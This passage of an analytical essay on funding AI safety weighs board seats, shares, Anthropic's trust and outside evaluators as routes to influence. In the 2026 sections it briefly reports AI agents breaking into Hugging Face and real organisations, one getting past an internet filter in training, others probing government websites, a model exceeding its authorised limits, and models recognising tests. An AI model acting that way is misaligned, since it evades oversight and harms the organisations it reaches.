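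Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and five colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, became president of Anthropic, a competitor, so he could hardly have stayed on OpenAI's board. He had held the seat for about four years, a year longer than the payments lasted. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year, but her duty as a director was to OpenAI, and the published terms gave Open Philanthropy no right to name Karnofsky's successor.

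In November 2023 the board used its greatest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, OpenAI reinstated him after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Toner was one of them. By the end of the year the voting members were Adam D'Angelo, who had served before the firing, and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

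The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had no control over the employees and investors, who could threaten to take their work and money elsewhere.

### The grant judged by its own questions

Open Philanthropy listed questions for its yearly reviews and for a fuller review after three years. No public version of the fuller review seems to exist, but the questions can be partly answered.

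| Question the funder set | What the record shows | What one can only infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the partnership changed what OpenAI does, or what the funder thinks? | Karnofsky held the seat for about four years | He may have made colleagues spend more time on safety, but no published decision is traceable to him |
| Is OpenAI still one of the few leading AI groups? | Yes. It released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 | None needed |
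| Do its leaders share the funder's views on risk? | Anthropic's founders left, and the board later fired Altman | The views had probably diverged, or had never been as close as they seemed |
| Is OpenAI a positive force, or is the funder helping it become one? | OpenAI did safety research and also sped up competition | Any net verdict depends on what other companies would have done |

Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important was excellent, but it doesn't show that its OpenAI board seat was worth having. The value of i depends on whether the seat changed OpenAI's activities.

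OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely, is the best candidate for a concrete change due to the grant, but OpenAI would very likely have adopted a similar charter without it. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI adopted the charter, but Dario Amodei wrote most of the text, according to TIME. Amodei was an OpenAI research leader who already cared about AI safety.

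Board influence is hard to trace, even for those who were there. A director may prevent a bad proposal simply because colleagues expect him to object, which the minutes won't record, and much of what the board does discuss is confidential. A lack of evidence is therefore not enough to call the grant a failure, but a funder can't count unrecorded successes either. On the available record, the grant bought access and a real vote for four years, and probably had a small effect on OpenAI's conduct.

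### Endorsement as a cost

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who has often criticised Open Philanthropy, objected at the time that the seat was expensive. OpenAI had pledges of about $1 billion, so $30 million came to only 3% of its expected endowment. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, it must have been getting something else, and he concluded that this was the public support of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so smaller safety groups could also infer from it how they ranked with the funder.

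OpenAI later said it had actually received about $130.5 million in donations, which makes the grant nearly a quarter of the total. Hoffman's calculation, which relies on pledges, therefore understates what the money meant to OpenAI. Another, more ordinary explanation for the price is that young organisations often offer board seats to major backers, because they want a good relationship with them and a single vote gives them little control. OpenAI's leaders seem to have seen the offer in roughly that way.

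That explanation does not help the funder much, because a seat the company gives up easily is unlikely to give its holder much power. Even if Hoffman is wrong about why the seat was cheap, he may be right that endorsing a company has a downside. Open Philanthropy openly hoped OpenAI would lend legitimacy to safety research, but its grant could also lend legitimacy to OpenAI. It could reassure a researcher who had doubts about joining the company, or an official who had doubts about trusting it.

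Endorsement belongs under harm (h) in the estimate, and its size depends on the funder. A $10 million gift from a leading safety charity might influence recruits and lawmakers, whereas the public would learn almost nothing about Anthropic from the same gift by an unknown donor. Giving anonymously avoids most of this harm, though the donor then can't use its name to press the company in public. The harm is also smaller if the funder publishes its disagreements with the company, especially if the company can't review the text first.

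### Whether OpenAI needed the money

A more serious charge is that the grant helped to build the company that later set off a commercial race. Defenders answer that OpenAI would almost certainly have got going without it. They think OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or its original backers would have paid in more of what they had promised.

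Critics reply that leading-edge research depends partly on luck, so more money buys more attempts. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one success in n experiments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% with $100 million and 73% with another $30 million. But if OpenAI could really have drawn on the whole $1 billion, the chance was already above 99.99%, and the grant made almost no difference.

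The dispute is largely about how much other money OpenAI could have raised on short notice. Its founders were well known, and investors have often backed such teams long before any breakthrough. To survive until the next experiment, OpenAI needed perhaps $30 million rather than $1 billion, and it could have accepted whatever valuation investors offered. The defenders seem closer to the truth, although they are too confident if they put the chance of any effect at zero.

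If they are right, the grant added little to the race or to OpenAI's safety research, because the company would have found the money anyway. The case for the grant then depends on influence. Karnofsky has defended the attempt to gain it. He held the OpenAI board seat himself and joined Anthropic in 2025, so he is not a neutral judge, but it is reasonable to assess a grant by what people knew when they made it. In 2017 few other funders were interested, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and a seat on its board was on offer. None of these conditions holds for Anthropic today.

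### Friends and critics of the developers

The argument over OpenAI is part of a wider disagreement about whether people worried about AI should ally themselves with the companies that build it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described this alliance in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). He wrote that AI safety works much like an imagined world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one "fossil fuel community", go to the same parties and move between jobs on the two sides.

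The argument for this arrangement is that some company will probably build advanced AI, and it may as well be one whose leaders know, hire and listen to safety researchers. If campaigners attacked the most careful companies, those companies might stop listening to them, and companies that care less about safety could take the lead. On this view, the leading developers have safety teams only because of years of friendly contact.

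Critics say the same contact makes a developer look responsible. A company with a safety team, a famous safety donor and friends in the research community can enjoy that reputation while it continues to build more capable models. People who hope for a job or a grant may also soften their criticism without anyone asking them to.

Recent events fit neither view perfectly. Developers have hired many safety researchers and given outsiders unusual access, which the alliance may well have made easier. But the promises of September 2026 came after public trouble: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown and for evaluators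 inside the companies, as a response to Coxon.

One resignation may have had more effect in a few weeks than the OpenAI seat had in four years, although Amodei may already have been considering such measures. Friendly relations seem to lead to access and jobs. There is much less evidence that they lead a company to make decisions it would rather avoid, which are the ones a funder would most want to influence.

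### What a shareholder can do at Anthropic

Buying shares is the other traditional way to get a say in a company. The five classes of stock in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus separate ownership from control almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
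| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, from a single share | No |

A funder who put $10 million into the offering has less than one vote in 100,000. Winning over other investors would not help much, because the founders' single Class F share has more votes than all the Class A shares together. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four people can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters.

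According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the founders will keep control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain with the company. The column says shareholders could do nothing about poor management. Even after the founders have gone, investors would not gain control quickly, because the board would then divide into three groups that stand for election in different years. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it would therefore take at least two elections to replace most of the directors whom ordinary shareholders can choose.

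Shareholders do get a little say. They can put questions to management and sometimes bring proposals to a vote, and even a losing proposal can draw attention to a problem. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, is a discouraging example. Activists raised a real problem, children's safety, at its annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them and their votes didn't make it fix the problem. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the same subject.

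Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where $10 million of stock is enough to gain one more right. Holders of at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock may sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Such a suit would be very hard to win, because courts normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. A decision about whether to release a model would usually meet that standard. The right may be useful as a threat in an extreme case, but a donor does not get it.

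The structure protects Anthropic from a safety funder just as it protects the company from investors who want faster profits. A funder who trusts the founders may see this as an advantage, but it exists whether or not the funder buys shares.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to keep its public purpose from giving way to profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements that insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment in October.

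Accounts of the trust often overstate its power by crediting it with choosing four of the seven directors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects three directors outright, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may break ties, but it cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay expects the founders to control this committee, and Daniela Amodei already sits on it.

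Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is unsafe and the company's managers want to release it.

1. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. Nor can they dismiss Dario Amodei, since their power works only through seats on the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.
2. They can replace the three directors they elect outright with people who share their view.
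3. They then need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with management, they cannot remove that person without the committee's consent.
4. If they find the fourth vote, the board can delay the model or appoint a new chief executive.
5. The founders can respond by dissolving the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

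Because all seven must agree, one founder who sides with the trustees can save the trust. But if the founders are united, the shareholder vote may not be much of an obstacle. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so a delay that hurt the share price would cost many of them a lot. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest when they campaigned for Altman.

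The trust's rules have changed since its early days. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan for the trustees to elect a growing number of directors over time. A sceptical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the worry then was that big investors might do so. Under the rules NPR describes, those investors can't dissolve the trust if even one founder objects. This protects the trust better from Amazon and Google, but makes its survival depend more on the founders.

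At Thanksgiving in 2023, days after OpenAI's board had fired Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients were worried that its board might also suddenly remove a successful chief executive. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that this could not happen. His assurance should be less comforting to a funder who is counting on the trust to remove the chief executive in an emergency.

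Still, the trust can put three independent-minded people on the board, where they can ask for information, vote no and resign publicly. The board also has a committee on safety and risk. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the listing will help too, because a public company has to answer far more questions. But none of this gives an outside funder a say, and everyone benefits from the disclosures without having to own a share.

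### Influence through the field

Field-building gives a funder no seat and no vote either. Its influence works through other people, whom the funder can help but not instruct.

Evaluators have the most direct route to influencing a developer, because they can publish findings that the company would rather not discuss. FAR.AI's study of manipulation by Google's Gemini, for example, led Google to change the model. Google had no obligation to act, but the finding was specific and embarrassing, and the fix was a small burden compared with delaying a product. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI and has an interest in its success.

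Standards can spread more widely. METR, when it was still called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer states in advance which abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised governments to publish similar ones. Few donors could have obtained this by giving money to each company. But the companies write these policies themselves and can change them, so the influence lasts only as long as they find it convenient.

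Laws are harder to undo. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Three nonprofits, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape it and organise support. They deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the senator behind the bill, Scott Wiener, had already carried a stricter one that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and would probably have tried again without them.

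People may be the field's most lasting form of influence and the hardest for a funder to direct. The advisers Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, took different paths. Amodei went on to run a frontier developer. Christiano left OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were already talented and well connected, so the funder can claim little credit for what they did. A training programme with hundreds of alumni should still expect a few to reach such posts, but it won't know in advance which ones or what they will do there.

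A clear advantage of funding the field is that an evaluator, a standard or a law can affect several developers at once, including those that would never take a safety donor's money. This influence also depends less on a single relationship. When Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, the published terms didn't let Open Philanthropy appoint his successor, whereas METR can lose access to one company and keep working with others. A developer can still deny an evaluator access, and a well-funded lobby can defeat a bill, so the average grant probably changes no important decision.

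### A test for claims of influence

Fundraisers and donors tend to speak of "a seat at the table" without saying what the person in the seat can do. Before counting influence as a benefit, a funder can ask which decision the support would affect, what right the funder would have to affect it, how long that right would last, and what the funder could do if the recipient ignored it.

| Support | Decision | Right | Duration | If ignored |
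| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI board seat | Anything before the board, including the choice of chief executive | One director's vote | About four years | Vote against, resign or speak publicly |
| Restricted gift to a developer | How the company records and uses the gift | A contract | Until the money runs out | Demand repayment if the contract allows it, or withhold the next payment |
| $10 million of Anthropic shares | General shareholder matters | A negligible vote and a right to sue | As long as the funder holds them | Ask questions, sue or sell |
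| Grant to an outside evaluator | None directly, though findings may affect a model's release | The evaluator's agreement with the developer | Until either side ends it | The evaluator can publish, within the agreement |
| Training place | None | None | Possibly a whole career | Nothing |
| Work on a law | Whatever the law covers | None for the funder, but the state can enforce the law | Until repeal | Report breaches to the regulator |

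Paying in instalments strengthens the funder's position in most of these cases, provided that the recipient needs the next payment. A small nonprofit needs it, but a company with Anthropic's reserves would hardly notice a missing $5 million, so threatening to withhold it would give the funder no influence.

The funder can calculate i from the answers by multiplying the chance that its support changes the decision by the value of the change. The hypothetical developer spends $300 million a year on safety, which pays for about 230 research-years at $1.3 million each. A 10% increase lasting one year would add 23 research-years, which would be worth 23 benchmark research-years in use if q is 2 and u is 0.5. The value of i is then 0.23 if a gift has a 1% chance of causing that increase, and 2.3 if public findings from a well-funded evaluator have a 10% chance of causing it.

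The product in the estimate does not include influence, so the funder has to adjust influence for additionality (a) separately. If a is 0.43 because other donors or the developers themselves might have paid the evaluator, the 2.3 falls to about 1.

For a gift of $10 million in late 2026, reasonable starting values for i are 0 for Anthropic shares, 0.2 for a restricted gift to Anthropic, 1 for outside evaluation and 0.4 for training or general research. Work on laws could be worth far more than any of these or nothing, so a single figure would be misleading. The probabilities behind the other values are guesses too, but each refers to a decision that a funder can check later. If a fundraiser cannot name the decision, i should be 0.

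## Commercial incentives and how much to discount for them

A developer can accept a gift for safety research, spend the first year's money as agreed, and then move the team to a product because a rival has pulled ahead. Redirection (d) allows for such losses. It depends on how much the company's interests differ from the public's, and on what the company does when they differ.

### Why a company stops too early

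Suppose a developer faces an 8% chance of an accident that would do $60 billion of damage. The developer would bear $6 billion of this, in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Each $100 million of safety work halves the chance of the accident.

| Total safety spending | Chance of the accident | What the last $100 million saves the company | What it saves everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
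| $100 million | 4% | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
| $200 million | 2% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| $300 million | 1% | $60 million | $600 million |
| $400 million | 0.5% | $30 million | $300 million |
| $500 million | 0.25% | $15 million | $150 million |
| $600 million | 0.125% | $7.5 million | $75 million |

A company that considers only its own profit spends $200 million, because a third $100 million would save it only $60 million. The best amount for society as a whole is $500 million, which would lower the risk to 0.25%, compared with 2% at $200 million.

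Delays widen the gap. If each $100 million of safety work also delays a release and loses the company $50 million in sales, the second $100 million costs it $150 million in total but saves it only $120 million. The company then stops after the first $100 million, with the risk at 4%. Most of the lost sales go to a rival, so the public loses much less from the delay than the company does.

Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for more of the damage they cause. But no company can pay more than it is worth, so other people would always bear most of the damage from the worst accidents.

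### A race with several teams

Competition can push safety down even when a disaster would hurt the company as much as anyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of this:

1. There are n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability somewhere between 0 and µ, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
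2. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. The quantity e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
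5. The teams adjust their safety levels until none of them can do better by changing its own, which is known as a Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost, which gives

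s = µ / (en), and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ / (en)

When µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. It gains just as much from skimping on safety however many rivals it has.

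This result has an exception. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only the less able teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them wins. With e = 0.5 and abilities spread widely enough (µ = 5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When every team also knows every other team's ability, adding teams always increases the danger.

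The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner, identical motives, no regulators and no customers who might punish carelessness. It is mainly useful to a funder for showing which changes matter. A $10 million gift to an existing developer doesn't change n, the number of developers, but seed money for another frontier developer could raise n and therefore the risk, unless the new company takes precautions that the others then copy.

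Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Similarly, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building highly capable AI, and to help it instead. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Sam Altman agreed to keep it. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei then found that Microsoft's investment deal let it block any merger, and he had to read the provision aloud before Altman would accept that it existed. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

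### Where profit and safety agree

Companies have good commercial reasons to do a lot of safety work. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so building safe models also attracts customers. Incidents can drive customers away. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thinks misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the companies can keep growing.

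Anthropic is quite exposed to commercial pressure. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop paying at any time, the Los Angeles Times reports. Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

But customers react to problems they can see, such as a model deleting files or inventing figures. They are much less likely to notice a dangerous tendency that appears once in a million conversations, and they never use models that the company keeps internal. The company may miss dangerous tendencies too. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise tests, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

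The same customers will also leave for a more capable rival. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz partly blames models that users disliked and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Losing customers this way hurts a company's revenue within three months, whereas neglecting research on rare failures may do it no financial harm for years. Customers therefore give a developer a strong reason to make its products reliable but only a weak reason to hold back a powerful model.

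### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus it published before its listing, Anthropic describes its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It calls this its Company Purpose and told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

That sentence is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, and lawyers have every reason to mention anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. The parts about money and competition are more informative:

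- Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" in a draft and said its returns were unclear. It also said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.
- The company warned that competitive pressure, rapid growth or the loss of senior staff could draw it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.
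- New models may arrive so quickly that Anthropic has too little time to evaluate and safeguard them.
- On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI.

The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but in September Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The figure is useful but hard to interpret, because it covers one week and depends on what the company counts as safety. It is consistent with the starting value of 0.03 for f, the share of an extra dollar that Anthropic would spend on safety. For example, if research takes half of the company's computing power, 6% of research is 3% of the total.

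The company's computing contracts also make it expensive to slow down. Anthropic cannot cancel many of them, so it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. From December 2026 it expects to owe SpaceX's AI subsidiary alone about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use some of this capacity to serve customers, but if a long pause also led customers to leave, it would have less income to pay its bills.

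The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* describes Anthropic's argument that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. This may be true, since some failures appear only in advanced models. But the argument also lets managers sincerely describe almost any spending on better models as part of the mission, so an agreement that restricts a gift to "safety" needs to define the word.

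### Promises the companies made

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. The team of about 25 people got its chips from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

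The pledge was smaller than it sounded. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year or most of it in the final year. If OpenAI's compute doubled each year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.3% of the total by July 2027. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If the percentages refer to the same total, this would be 20–40% of what OpenAI promised, even if the pledge meant only 5% a year.

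OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and argued that safety work should concentrate on rigorously testing models in development, with less theorizing about future ones. That is reasonable, and OpenAI has since done useful work of this kind. But this view doesn't explain why the company promised the compute and then refused requests for it.

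Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, though another said they had existed from the start. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal and afterwards lost the standing he needed to argue for the team's chips. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to guard a company's mission will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024.

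Anthropic had promised in its responsible scaling policy to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but it removed this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's reasoning resembles the race model, in which a team that slows down alone mostly improves a rival's chance of winning.

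Anthropic announced the change openly, and its new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports, which outsiders such as METR can review. But the promise mattered most when a rival was close behind, and Anthropic withdrew it before accepting the risk of being overtaken. In June the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers worldwide agreed to it and it could be enforced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A funder should expect Anthropic to accept large delays only when its competitors do too.

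### Pauses in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped important work in 2026:

- Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June and restored it in early July. Hindustan Times reports that the company reworked its safeguards in between and says it now works more closely with the US government on testing.
- Anthropic wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests.
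- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July incident at Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.
- OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.
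- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of these because OpenAI gave up a product launch in response to a test result. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both steps were costly for a company competing with Anthropic for customers and capital.

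Still, the companies were under unusual scrutiny at the time, so nobody can tell whether they would have done the same without it. Several of the pauses were also short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The assessment it agreed with METR in November covers a particular training run, which suggests that the wider pause has ended or soon will.

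The record suggests that the pressure on a company at the time predicts its behaviour better than its earlier promises do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without having specifically promised to, but withheld compute it had promised to the Superalignment team. This is a concern for a donor whose project depends on a company keeping a promise for three years without public attention.

### How the conflict lowers both options

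When profit and safety conflict, a developer may cancel the work a donor has paid for, which raises d. It may also ignore outside research that would be expensive to act on, which lowers adoption (u). A funder can avoid counting the same loss twice by putting cancelled work under d and finished work that the company doesn't use under u, even if the company's own staff did it.

For outside work, u depends heavily on how difficult the findings are to act on. Suppose developers adopt half of the findings that need only a small fix and a tenth of those that would delay a release. If 30% of a laboratory's findings need only a small fix and the rest would delay a release, u is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. This is close to the starting value of 0.2 for independent research, so the funder doesn't need to reduce that value again. A laboratory that studies only problems whose fixes would delay a release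 should get a lower u, unless a regulator can compel companies to act.

A company that ignores a published paper in 2026 can still return to it after an accident, but if the company cancels a confidential project halfway through, the donor's money may have produced nothing that anyone else can use.

### How far the field depends on developers

The wider field also has commercial ties. Some of its money comes from developers or people who own shares in them, and many of its researchers would like to work for those companies.

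The OpenAI Foundation is a large-scale example of this difficulty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounts for most of its wealth and that its board overlaps almost completely with the company's. Because the foundation is legally a public charity, it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year as most large foundations do. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, sees the connection as an advantage because the foundation can give away more if the company succeeds. But the people deciding on grants would also reduce the foundation's wealth if they funded work whose findings hurt OpenAI.

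OpenAI introduced a $2 million programme for research on AI harms in late 2025. Critics called it "grantwashing", arguing that small grants create conflicts of interest for researchers and do not address the largest risks. OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics, seeking their internal messages and information about any ties to Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Some of these nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

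However, a grant from a developer doesn't silence everyone. PICO California, a network of community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of the foundation. It received $450,000 from the foundation anyway, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual legal ones, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition. But PICO California had less to lose than an AI safety laboratory that needs access to OpenAI's models.

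Donations from shareholders create a financial risk as well as a conflict of interest. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its income from people whose wealth is in AI shares, and those donors give in proportion to that wealth. If the shares fall by 60%, the nonprofit loses 30% of its income. Developers may cut their own safety teams at the same time. The field will become more exposed to this risk if Anthropic's founders and staff give even a small part of what they have pledged.

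Such donors' interests can matter even if the donors never interfere, because a grantee can work out that a campaign for a long pause in AI development might make its donors poorer. Some outside researchers also own shares in a developer because they used to work there. In 2024 former OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. According to Kahn, Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, was embarrassed by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Until then, an outside expert with valuable OpenAI shares could have had a strong reason to stay quiet, and readers would not have known.

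The effect of hoping for a job is harder to measure because it never appears in a grant report. A fellow who wants to join Anthropic next year may choose a topic its researchers like and leave out a paragraph they would dislike. This reduces quality (q) rather than increasing d, because the fellow still does safety research.

### Safeguards for both kinds of gift

Several precautions are cheap enough for a funder to ask for, though none removes the problem.

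| Safeguard | What it protects against | Its main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed amount of compute each quarter, on a named type of chip | A vague promise like OpenAI's 20% | The company can relabel other work as safety |
| Yearly payments that depend on delivery | Cancellation after the first year | A rich company hardly needs the next payment |
| A right to publish, including after cancellation | Confidential work that disappears | Few developers will agree to it for sensitive results |
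| A cap on income from any one developer and its shareholders | Dependence on one company | Donor-advised funds can hide where money came from |
| Immediate sale of donated shares | A fall in the share price | It doesn't protect donations that haven't arrived |
| Disclosure of shares and job applications | Hidden conflicts of interest | Readers learn of a conflict but can't tell what it changed |
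| A waiting period before an evaluator may join the company it assessed | Favourable reports written in hope of a job | California law makes such agreements hard to enforce, and good candidates may refuse |

A promise is more reliable if someone outside the company can enforce it. When OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, and its nonprofit's safety committee can now halt the release of a model. The committee's members are part-time and would face great pressure to let a profitable release go ahead, but the states can take OpenAI to court if it breaks those conditions. A private donor's contract covers much less and costs a lot to enforce.

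A funder whose wealth has nothing to do with AI can pay for work that AI shareholders and developers may avoid, such as studies of how a pause in AI development would work or support for former employees who want to speak publicly. If an evaluator already has large donors with AI shares, $1 million from such a funder may be worth more than its share of the budget suggests, because the evaluator can then more easily refuse the other donors' money.

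### Setting d from the record

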